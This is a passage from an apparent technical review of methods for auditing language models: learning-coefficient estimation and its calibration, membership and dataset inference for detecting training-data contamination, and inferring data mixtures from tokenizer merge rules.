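| *w*₁²*w*₂², weights between −1 and 1 | 2ε^(1/2) × (2 + ln(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 |

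Each weight that needs ordinary precision adds 1/2 to λ, so a conventional statistical model with *d* weights has λ = *d*/2. A weight that has no effect adds nothing. In the last row, either weight may be large if the other is tiny, which makes the low-loss region larger than it would be for a single *w*² and produces the logarithm. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when halving an already small error.

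Rescaling the weights is no longer a problem, because it changes *c* but not λ. The strip of good weights is about seven times narrower near *w*₁ = 10, *w*₂ = 0.1 than near *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1, but the width of each strip is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 in both places. Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates for the weights.

The theory also connects λ with generalisation. If a model learned from *n* examples by Bayesian inference, weighing every possible setting of its weights by how well it fits, its expected excess loss on new data would be about λ/*n*. With 100,000 examples, that is 0.001 for a λ of 100 and 0.1 for a λ of 10,000. Developers don't train networks this way, so the connection needs to be tested on real networks. λ also tends to rise when a model learns more that is true, so a high λ is not in itself a sign of memorising.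 λ bears on the clock question only when the losses are equal.

### Sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with billions of dimensions, but λ also determines how much the loss rises, on average, when weights are sampled at random near the minimum. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, then the amount of weight space at a given excess loss K is proportional to K^(λ − 1). Suppose we draw weights with probability density proportional to e^(−*t*K). Their excess loss then follows a gamma distribution with average λ/*t*, so multiplying the average by *t* gives λ.

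Lau and colleagues' estimator applies this idea with *t* = *n*β:

estimate of λ = *n*β × (average loss near *w*\* − loss at *w*\*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and theory recommends β = 1/ln *n*. To draw the weights, they use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, or SGLD, which is ordinary training with added noise and a pull back to the starting point:

1. Start at the trained weights *w*\* and record the loss.
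2. Pick a small batch of training examples and calculate the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest.
3. Move the weights slightly against the gradient, and slightly back towards *w*\*.
4. Add a small random number to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. Throw away the early part of the run, in which the loss is still climbing.
6. Average the loss over the rest of the run, subtract the loss from step 1 and multiply by *n*β.

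In symbols, each round changes the weights by

−(*s*/2) × [*n*β × gradient + γ × (*w* − *w*\*)] + random noise of variance *s*

where *s* is the step size and γ is the strength of the pull. Without the noise the weights would settle at the bottom, and without the pull they might leave for some other minimum.

For K = *w*² a perfect sampler would produce a bell curve with variance 1/(2*n*β + γ). That is also the average of K, so the estimate is

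*n*β / (2*n*β + γ)

With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,400. If γ is 1, the estimate is 0.499997, and the true value is 0.5. With *n*β = 30 and γ = 300, values researchers later used for language models, the estimate would be 0.083. A strong pull keeps the weights from exploring the valley, so the valley seems wider than it is.

Real samplers can also fail in other ways, and Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights stay too close to *w*\* and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. They recommend a γ between 1 and 10 and enough steps for the loss to level off completely, because the estimate can be far too low if the loss is still rising, even slowly.

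### Networks with a known coefficient

The assessor has to choose *s*, β, γ and the length of the run, and would like to test these choices on networks with a known λ. Most such networks are *deep linear networks*, whose layers only multiply and add. A deep linear network is equivalent to a single layer, however many layers it has, so it isn't useful as a product. But like practical networks, it has many equivalent weight settings, and in 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient.

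For example, a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 5 outputs has 50 + 25 = 75 weights. An ordinary model with 75 weights would have λ = 75/2 = 37.5. But this network's two layers multiply to give a 5 × 10 matrix, which has only 50 entries, and different pairs of layers can give the same matrix. If the task needs all five hidden units, λ is 50/2 = 25.

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on 545 random deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely followed Aoyagi's formula. But *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that this formula gives the smallest λ among all the perfect solutions to a task, and other solutions may have a larger one. The test therefore compared the estimates with a lower bound on the true values, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed.

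Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark of networks for which the exact value of λ is known. It includes solutions with the smallest possible λ, in networks of up to about 100 million weights, and more typical solutions, in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. Each of the five samplers they tested had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it did. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two versions of SGLD that adjust the step size for each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks by λ more accurately, and many applications need only the ranking.

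No sampler was accurate for all solutions. On the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate for typical solutions but underestimated λ for those with the smallest λ. The two adaptive samplers overestimated λ for typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Existing proofs that SGLD works do not apply, because they assume that the loss does not steepen too quickly away from the minimum. This assumption is false for any deep linear network with more than one layer.

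Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, used 14 cases of the 10-input, 5-output type, with true values from 9 to 25. After they had tuned the sampler against known values, its estimates averaged 99% of the true values and ranked the cases almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. A crude proxy, the number of hidden units multiplied by the number the task needs, reached 0.99. A high correlation in such a test is therefore a minimum requirement and gives little reason to prefer a measure over a simpler one.

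A method that works on deep linear networks, where the true complexity is known, may not work on other networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that deep linear networks do not show every way in which weights can be redundant.

### What happens in larger networks

A practical network has no known true value to compare an estimate with. Lau and colleagues say that their estimates for ResNet18, an image-recognition network, cannot be calibrated, and they recommend comparing only models that differ in one respect. Their own comparison resembled the clock problem. They trained ResNet18 repeatedly on the same images, changing only the learning rate, the batch size or the momentum (how far each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones). Most runs reached a training loss of almost zero, so the loss could not be used to tell them apart. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher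 momentum all produced networks with lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images.

We would expect this result from the theory, but it does not establish that the estimates are close to λ. Flatness also did well on average in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but later failed in particular environments. None of the work described here has tested the learning coefficient on that scale.

A sampler can also fail without obvious warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated λ for parts of a small four-layer language model. When they set the step size too high, RMSPropSGLD returned an error value instead of a number, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. An assessor who ran only plain SGLD might put such an estimate into a certificate.

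The theory also requires *w*\* to be a minimum, but developers often stop training before reaching one. The sampler may then find lower losses nearby, which makes the estimate negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, where the loss is a straight slope of steepness *g*. With *n*β = 30 and γ = 300, the estimate is −3*g*², which depends on the slope and the settings but not on complexity.

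Cai uses how much the loss varies during the run instead of how much it rises, so the starting loss isn't needed. For the gamma distribution above, the variance is λ/*t*², so multiplying it by *t*² also gives λ. But the loss also changes with the batch of examples used to measure it, which adds noise to the variance. In small networks trained to read handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance at one stage of training. After Cai subtracted it, the measure fell and then rose again in all five training runs. The uncorrected measure kept falling while the corrected one rose.

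Estimates for language models are also implausibly small. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) got values in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and they list this among the serious problems with current practice. The recommended β was too small for stable estimates, so they set *n*β to 30, with γ at 300. They ran the sampler for only 100 to 200 steps per run, whereas Lau and colleagues used 10,000 to 50,000 for linear networks. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took 3.5 hours on a powerful chip.

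These settings are far from the theory, in which λ describes what happens as the tolerated loss approaches zero. By the formula, with *n*β = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 during sampling. A rise of that size divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 28, so most of the sampled models are badly damaged.

We can also estimate the volume itself at a chosen tolerance, instead of the exponent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this with far fewer samples and without requiring a minimum of the loss. Such volumes may also help detect misaligned models. But volume depends on the tolerance and on the scale of the weights, as it did for the two strips.

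### A cross-check against compression

Without true values, Urdshals and colleagues looked for a second measure that ought to agree with λ. They chose compressibility. Developers routinely *quantise* models, rounding each weight to one of a small number of values to save memory. If a model's good weights occupy a large region, coarse rounding should leave it inside that region, and if they occupy a small one, it should need a finer grid. From the volume law, the researchers derived an approximate rule for the number of bits per weight that keeps the rise in loss below ε:

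bits per weight ≈ (λ/*d*) × log₂(1/ε)

where *d* is the number of weights.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. They used copies of each model saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps, leaving out later copies because training seemed to have become unstable. For each copy, they estimated λ with an adaptive version of SGLD. They then rounded the weights to finer and finer grids until the loss rose by no more than 0.5, and recorded the grid size.

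Copies with higher estimates of λ needed finer grids. Over long stretches of training, the points for each model lay close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98. Changing the tolerance barely changed the shape of the curves.

The R² of 0.98 makes the result look stronger than it is. The researchers fitted each line only to the stretch of training where the relation looked straight. Over that stretch, λ and the grid size both rise, and plotting the grid size against the number of training steps gives a similar curve. Any two quantities that rise steadily together correlate strongly, so the fit cannot show that λ predicts compressibility better than the number of training steps does.

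Other kinds of damage gave less consistent results. When the researchers compressed the models by *factorisation*, replacing some large tables of weights with products of smaller ones, the relation mostly held but levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight also gave the expected trend. Adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave no clear trend, probably because the overall size of the weights changes during training. Removing parts of the models at random produced curves too irregular to compare with λ.

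The measured effect is also much larger than the rule predicts. For the model with 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, raising λ by 100 should add about 0.000000014 bits per weight, which is far too little to notice, but the measured changes are easy to see on a graph. Either the estimates of λ are much too small, or the terms that the rule leaves out account for most of the effect. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the predicted relation but not its size.

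### How two measures can share a bias

Urdshals and colleagues describe compressibility as an independent check on their estimates. It is independent in one useful respect, because rounding involves no sampler. If the estimates were only sampling error, they would be unlikely to line up with the grid sizes. They did line up, which gives some reason to think that the estimates reflect a real feature of the models.

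It gives less reason to think that this feature is λ. Isaac's argument about converging measurements requires unrelated methods, but sampling and rounding both move the weights away from their trained values and measure how much the loss rises. Anything that makes a model sensitive to disturbance is therefore likely to affect both, whether or not it changes λ.

For example, changing the two-weight network's weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 does not affect its behaviour or its λ of 1/2.

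| | *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 1 | *w*₁ = 10, *w*₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimate with *n*β = 30, γ = 300 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Values needed in the rounding grid | 3 | 17 |

The estimates in the table assume a perfect sampler. In the second network the loss is steeper, so the pull towards *w*\* matters less and the estimate is closer to the true value. Rounding is harder because one evenly spaced grid must represent both a large weight and a small one. Both measures therefore wrongly rate the second network as more complex. Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness does not apply to λ itself, but it does apply to estimates of λ made with these settings.

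Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, allow similar rescalings between some of their layers. If the size of Pythia's weights drifts during training, as the noise experiment suggests, part of the agreement between λ and compressibility could come from that drift. Regnault's comparison of air thermometers had the same weakness.

An assessor can check for this bias by rescaling some of a model's layers in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged, then repeating both measurements. Any change in the estimate of λ is an error. Lau and colleagues ran this kind of check on their estimator, but the result applies only to the settings they used. Comparing copies given the same amount of training on different data would remove the shared trend over time.

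At present the estimates are best suited to comparing copies of a model saved during a single training run and measured with the same settings. Urdshals and colleagues use them only this way, assuming that any error the settings introduce is similar at each step. Deciding which of two separately trained models has memorised its data is harder, because their weights may differ in scale as well as in what they encode. Researchers could calibrate the estimates for that task using models trained on random data, like those of Morris and colleagues, where the experimenter knows how much information each model had to memorise.

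## Removing confounds: testing what a model was trained on

A model that has memorised a text predicts its words with unusual confidence. *Membership inference* uses this confidence to test whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Authors and publishers want to know because of copyright, and people who compare models on public tests want to know because leaked questions can inflate a score. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that the idea can work on models that sort records into categories. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where even the presence of a record is sensitive.

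The usual sign that a model was trained on a text is a lower loss than expected. Some texts are easy for every model, so a page listing the twelve months has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. To allow for this, researchers subtract the loss of a second model, the *reference model*, on the same text, or divide the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib. They also average the loss over only the hardest words, or subtract the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text.

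### Near-chance results on fair comparisons

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested all of these scores on the Pythia models. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, has a test portion from the same sources that the developers kept out of training, so a score can't succeed just by telling Wikipedia from computer code. For the model with 12 billion weights, the AUROCs were mostly close to guessing:

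| Score | Wikipedia | arXiv papers | GitHub code | Whole Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| Loss minus reference model's loss | 0.579 | 0.555 | 0.559 | 0.558 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.690 | 0.515 |
| Loss on the hardest words | 0.517 | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.521 |
| Loss minus loss on altered copies | 0.520 | 0.519 | 0.660 | 0.511 |

Much of the signal that makes GitHub look like an exception may have nothing to do with training. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) used a filtered version of the same code data. The loss of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights scored 0.81, and a classifier that never queried the model scored nearly as high, at 0.79.

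Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons for the poor results. First, developers usually train a language model on each text only about once, which leaves little trace. On another family of models, AUROC rose steadily with the number of passes. Second, unseen texts overlap heavily with the training data. In the average held-back Wikipedia text, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training portion, and for GitHub it was 76.9%. This makes it unclear what "unseen" means. When the researchers changed a few words in a training text, it often scored as more clearly unseen than texts that really were unseen.

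Better attacks help only to a degree. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) applied one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many reference models, to language models with up to a billion weights. The attack detected training texts, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could not afford to train such reference models for a large commercial system.

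### Classifiers that never query the model

Earlier papers had reported much better results on a benchmark called WikiMIA. Its training texts come from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, and its unseen texts from pages on events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers, which use the texts but not the model. One simple rule labeled a text as training data if the latest date in it fell before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of the training texts and a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

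Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets they examined. Some of these datasets had been carefully built to avoid the problem. One compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, just after a model's training data ended. But GPT-4 came out that March, and a large computer-vision conference had its deadline the same month. March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the conference's file name. The published attacks may have detected some real trace of training, but nobody can tell how much from such data.

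Newer benchmarks have the same flaw. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reached an AUROC of 0.999 on an updated WikiMIA without querying any model, and between 0.986 and 0.999 on four sets of images.

The best current evidence comes from *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), which used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all the training data. For each of nine kinds of text, the researchers looked for unseen texts from the same source and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with the training data. They then searched for training texts that matched the unseen ones in vocabulary, length and, where known, date. Where OLMo's developers had kept only texts above some quality score, the researchers took training texts from just above the cutoff and unseen texts from just below it. A blind word-count classifier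 scored 0.50 at telling the two resulting sets apart.

On these matched sets, the best of 18 attacks had an average AUROC of 0.68. Among the attacks that needed no labelled examples, the best was one of the oldest, loss divided by compressed size. The attacks worked better as models grew from 1 to 13 billion weights, then levelled off. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other texts. Deliberately mismatching the two sets changed AUROCs by up to 0.42.

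An AUROC of 0.68 is well above chance but provides weak evidence about a single text. If the scores for seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate catches only about 16% of the training texts. Flagging a text therefore multiplies the odds that it was in the training data by about 3. One response is to judge a list of texts together. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to limit the share of texts in such a list that are wrongly identified as training data.

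### Pooling many weak signals

*Dataset inference* asks about a whole collection, such as a benchmark or everything one author has posted. Pratyush Maini and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Take the suspect texts and a comparison set that the model has certainly not seen.
2. Calculate several membership scores for every text in both sets.
3. Use part of the texts to find the weights that best combine the scores into one.
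4. On the remaining texts, test whether the suspect set looks more familiar on average than the comparison set.

The result is a *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect texts. A small p-value counts as evidence of training. But the calculation assumes that, without that training, the two sets would score the same on average.

Suppose that each set has *n* texts and that loss varies from text to text with a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* independent losses varies by only σ/√*n*. The difference between two such averages varies by σ × √(2/*n*), so

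measured difference = *m* + *b* + noise of size σ × √(2/*n*)

where *m* is the effect of training and *b* is the *bias*, the difference that would exist anyway because the texts are not alike. A hundred times as many texts means a tenth of the noise, but *m* and *b* stay the same.

For example, let σ be 0.5, and suppose that the model never saw either set, so *m* is 0. The comparison texts happen to be slightly harder, with an average loss 0.02 higher. If the assessor reports training whenever p is below 0.05, the chance of a false verdict grows with the amount of data:

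| Texts in each set | Noise in the difference | Typical p-value | Chance of the verdict "trained" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.39 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.002 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 0.0022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | over 99.9% |

If the sets matched perfectly and training had lowered the loss by 0.02, every number in the table would be the same. The test can show only that *m* + *b* is above zero, not whether *m* or *b* is responsible. A bias in the opposite direction could hide the effect of training.

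The bias in this example would give an AUROC of only 0.511 on single texts, almost the same as the 0.513 that Duan and colleagues got from plain loss on the whole Pile. Pooling makes a signal that faint usable, but it amplifies a mismatch of the same size just as much.

### Exchangeable comparison sets

The bias disappears if the two sets are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could tell them apart better than chance if the model had trained on neither. The labels "suspect" and "comparison" would then be arbitrary, so the assessor can run a test by shuffling them many times and counting how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much as the real ones. With ten texts in each set, there are 184,756 ways to divide the twenty. If the real division gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1 in 184,756, whatever the distribution of losses.

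*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) lists three ways to get such sets. The most reliable is random injection, which means dividing a pool of texts at random before training and putting only one half into the training data. The sets are then exchangeable by construction, but the method requires control over what goes into training, or at least over what gets published. Braun recommends that benchmark makers hold back a random part of their benchmark for later audits.

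A commissioned twin is a new set of items written to resemble an existing one. GSM8K is a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and GSM1k contains 1,000 newer problems that match it in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve them. Some models score up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. They may have memorised GSM8K, but the new problems could also be harder in some unmatched way. A blind classifier can check whether the two sets match in wording.

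The remaining option is a held-out split of the same corpus, like the test portion of the Pile. It can fail if the sources change over time, and filtering it may also introduce bias. The blind classifier that scored 0.79 on GitHub code used a version with unseen texts removed if they overlapped too much with the training data. Braun's blind classifier, on a different sample of the Pile's GitHub code, was right only 49% of the time. The filter may have caused the difference, since it removed ordinary-looking code only from the unseen set.

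Braun points out that most benchmarks have no exchangeable comparison set of any kind.

### False positives and synthetic comparison text

Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the suspect and comparison sets come from a random split. For *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger and randomly divided them into three groups. They trained a small Pythia model on one group, then ran dataset inference with the second as the suspect set and the third as the comparison. The model had been trained on neither, but p was 0.002 or lower in all five versions of the test. A blind classifier could barely tell the groups apart, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.59.

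The researchers blame differences in topic between posts. Their way of counting probably made this worse, because they took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and passages from the same post share a subject, so they are not independent readings.

One proposed method generates the comparison text. It cuts the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens and shuffles them, then fine-tunes a language model on some of the passages and has it write new endings for the others. The original endings become the suspect set, and the generated endings become the comparison set. The generated endings resembled the originals much more closely than paraphrases did. A blind classifier distinguished GPT-4's paraphrases from the originals with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.52 on the generated endings.

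Since even 0.52 leaves some bias, the method also trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores improve the separation, the improvement should come from the suspect model's training, because the text-only classifier already accounts for differences in style. On the blog posts, p was 0.01 for the group used in training and 0.13 for an unseen group. On 16 parts of the Pile, p was at most 0.04 for training texts and at least 0.06 for unseen ones, so a threshold of 0.05 gave the right answer every time, although p was between 0.06 and 0.09 for four of the unseen sets. Without this correction, the method wrongly reported training on unseen text.

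Later tests were less encouraging. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on 335 questions with known answers, across 25 models. The methods were right on 201, or 60%. One experiment used four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, with each set limited to 2,000 documents, about as many as a benchmark might have. The synthetic-text method missed all 16 cases of real training and raised four false alarms. The researchers think 2,000 documents are too few to train a good generator. Ordinary dataset inference, which used real held-out text, was right in 28 of 32 cases.

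That good result depended on the Pile's matched test portion. When the researchers applied ordinary dataset inference to the training and test splits of actual benchmarks, differences between the splits produced false signs of training. They recommend the method only if the assessor has a comparison set that is both unseen and closely matched.

These methods also need token probabilities, which most commercial providers withhold. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, used only the output text. They fine-tuned a model on part of the suspect data and measured how much its completions changed, expecting a larger change if the model had already been trained on that data. On Pythia-410M, with the Pile's own splits, the AUROC was 0.979. On GPT-3.5, they reported a p-value of 0.00006 for books in the training data and 0.71 for books outside it. But those books came from BookMIA,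 where the books outside the training data all date from 2023 or later, and the blind classifier of Das and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.914 on that dataset. The age of the books could therefore partly explain the GPT-3.5 result.

### Looking for familiarity inside the model

In August 2026, Braun looked for traces of training in a model's internal activity instead of its loss. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Braun trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to use these numbers to tell suspect items from comparison items. An earlier probe of this kind had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. On models with deliberately injected test items, where dates could not help tell the two groups apart, its AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519.

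A probe will use any difference between the two sets, so Braun made several choices to remove confounds. The probe reads the model's state before the answer to a question appears, because otherwise it might detect that the model can answer correctly, which could be due to ability rather than training.

Braun also ignores how well the probe separates the sets overall and looks at how its accuracy changes from layer to layer. Differences in wording are already visible at the input, while memory of an item should add something deeper in the network. The statistic is

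*T* = sum over layers of *w* × (*A* − *P*)

where *A* is the probe's accuracy at a layer. The weights *w* add up to zero, so anything that raises accuracy equally at every layer cancels out. *P* is the accuracy of a *placebo* comparison, which divides the comparison set into two halves that differ in some surface feature. The model has seen neither half, so *P* estimates how differences in wording alone would look at that layer.

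To get a p-value, Braun shuffles the labels and fits the probe again each time. The comparison set is twice the size of the suspect set, so that the placebo uses as many texts as the main comparison. Simulations with no contamination, where the false positive rate should have been 5%, showed what happens without these precautions:

| Braun's choice | Simpler alternative | False positives with the alternative | With Braun's choice |
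|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy across layers | Accuracy above that of a blind classifier with many features | 98.8% | 2.5% |
| Measured placebo profile | Assuming a flat profile | 71.7% | 5.0% |
| Refitting the probe after each shuffle | Keeping the fitted probe and resampling the items | up to 8.7% | 2.0–2.5% |
| Full-sized placebo | Half-sized placebo | 21.7% | 6.7% |

Braun then tried the method on real models. Two small Pythia models showed no sign of contamination on matched parts of the Pile, with p-values from 0.94 to 1.00, as expected, because the models had seen each text about once. On WikiMIA, a blind classifier was right about 86% of the time, so the protocol returned no verdict.

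The hardest test used models with 1.4 billion weights from an earlier study, which had added a random part of PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, to the training data. One model's data contained 7 copies of each added item, and another's contained 50. Because the items were chosen at random, the included and excluded sets were exchangeable, and a blind classifier was right only about 51% of the time. Braun ran the test with the probe reading either the whole record or only the question.

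| Copies in training | Text the probe read | Original p | Spread of the correction relative to the null | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Whole record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Whole record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

Braun had several reasons to doubt the result, although its p-value of 0.0075 would count as a detection by the usual standard. The effect appeared with 7 copies but not with 50, even though more copies should leave a stronger trace. Reading only the question gave an effect in the opposite direction. The result was significant only after subtracting the placebo profile.

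The placebo caused the problem because it depends on a random division of the comparison set, but the shuffling test treated it as a fixed number. When Braun repeated the division with eight random seeds, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the *null*, the spread of results that shuffling produces when there is no effect. The correction removed a bias but added more noise than the test allowed for.

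A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above zero. If the null has a spread of 1 and the correction an independent spread of 1.31, their combined spread is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65. The result is then only 1.47 standard deviations above zero, which gives a rough p-value of about 0.07. Braun's fuller calculation gave 0.0745, and the protocol issued no verdict.

The simulations had missed this because their placebo split the texts by the feature that made them differ. With real text, an assessor has to guess which feature that is, and a poor guess makes the split nearly arbitrary. Braun now requires every audit to report how much the correction varies and to include that variation in the p-value. The new calculation is approximate because it assumes that the two sources of noise are independent and estimates one of them from eight repetitions.

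These models had trained on the items, so "contaminated" was the correct answer in all four tests. Reporting the one low p-value would have given a true conclusion from a faulty calculation, which could just as easily have flagged a clean model as contaminated. The corrected method avoids that error, but it failed to detect items that a model had seen 50 times, so a negative result on another model would be weak evidence that the model is clean.

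### Why these tests rarely prove training

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a more basic problem than poorly matched sets. An author who accuses a developer has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, which here is the chance of a positive result for a model built in the same way but without the author's text. Measuring that rate means training many such models, which the paper calls sampling from the null. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

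Testing the one existing model on other unseen texts does not measure the false positive rate for the disputed text. Suppose that models built without the disputed article have a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal chance, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen article. A test that reports training whenever the loss is below 0.5 will raise no false alarms on the other articles, however many the author tries, but its false positive rate on the disputed article is 50%.

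Choosing comparison texts from just after the end of the training data reduces differences in date, but it limits the test to texts from just before that point. If the developer stopped collecting from that source a year earlier, the model was trained on none of the texts being tested.

An author could also compare the published text with unpublished drafts. The researchers object that publication changes the rest of the internet, which can also end up in the training data. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". If a developer removes every word of the books from the training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, the real text will still be more familiar to the model than a version about Leo Osborne. Synthetic comparison text seems open to the same objection, since other websites may quote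 an author's real endings but not the generated ones. So does a commissioned twin, if people have discussed the original problems online.

Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions. One is a *canary*, a meaningless random string that an owner hides in a text before publishing it. Suppose that a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article. Later it calculates the model's loss on that number and on 999 other random numbers. If the model has not trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, so the chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000. In general, if *k* is the lowest rank that counts as a detection and the list has *N* candidates,

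false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

This holds for any model that is independent of the choice of number, so nobody has to train another model. The number must be useless to readers so that nobody repeats it elsewhere. Because choosing numbers at random makes the bias *b* zero, a publisher could also give each of 10,000 articles its own number and pool the ranks.

A *watermark* applies the same idea to a whole text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and favours green ones when generating the text. A model that trains on it picks up a slight preference for green words. In one example of watermarked text, 28 words were green when about 9 would be expected by chance, a result with a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. According to Zhang and colleagues, tests for this preference can detect training even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

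Canaries and watermarks both require planning, and Braun notes that widely used benchmarks such as MMLU and MATH carry no canary. For text that is already public, the remaining exception is to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word. If an assessor tries |*P*| prompts and |*U*| continuations are about equally plausible, the false positive rate is roughly |*P*|/|*U*|. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because only one continuation is plausible. A news report could continue in very many ways, so a model that produces several exact sentences from a short prompt has almost certainly trained on them, or on a copy. Nobody can calculate |*U*| exactly, but for a long passage it is so large that the exact number hardly matters. Failure to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model didn't train on it, since a model can train on a text without being able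 to recite it.

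## Allowing for interactions between parts

An assessor may ask what share of a model's training data was code, or French, rather than whether the model was trained on a particular book. The answer is a list of shares, but the available measurements combine them. Recovering the list is easiest when each part of the data contributes to the measurement independently of the others. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, found such a measurement in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens for a language model.

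### Recovering a mixture from a tokenizer

Most developers build tokenizers with *byte-pair encoding*. A program splits sample text into words, and the words into bytes, which for English are single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, joins that pair into a new token throughout the text, and repeats the process. Each join becomes a *merge rule*, and the finished tokenizer is an ordered list of rules, often 100,000 or more. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd rule joins a semicolon to a line break, a sign that the sample contained a lot of code. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate their costs.

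The order of the rules limits what the mixture can have been. Suppose that the sample contained only English and code, and that three pairs occur this often per 1,000 bytes:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 20 | 5 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 30 |
| i + n | 16 | 8 |

If the rules come in the order shown, "t + h" was at least as frequent in the mixture as the semicolon pair. If α is the share of code, then 20(1 − α) + 5α ≥ 30α, so α is at most 0.44. The semicolon pair was at least as frequent as "i + n", so 30α ≥ 16(1 − α) + 8α, and α is at least 0.42. Two rules therefore narrow the share of code to between 42% and 44%.

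In general, let α*ᵢ* be the share of category *i*, and let *c*(*i*, *p*) be the frequency of pair *p* in sample text from that category, after applying all the earlier rules. If the next rule joins pair *m*, then for every other pair *p*

sum over *i* of α*ᵢ* × *c*(*i*, *m*) ≥ sum over *i* of α*ᵢ* × *c*(*i*, *p*)

The assessor's samples are not the developer's actual text, so some of these inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and use linear programming to find the shares that minimize the total violation.

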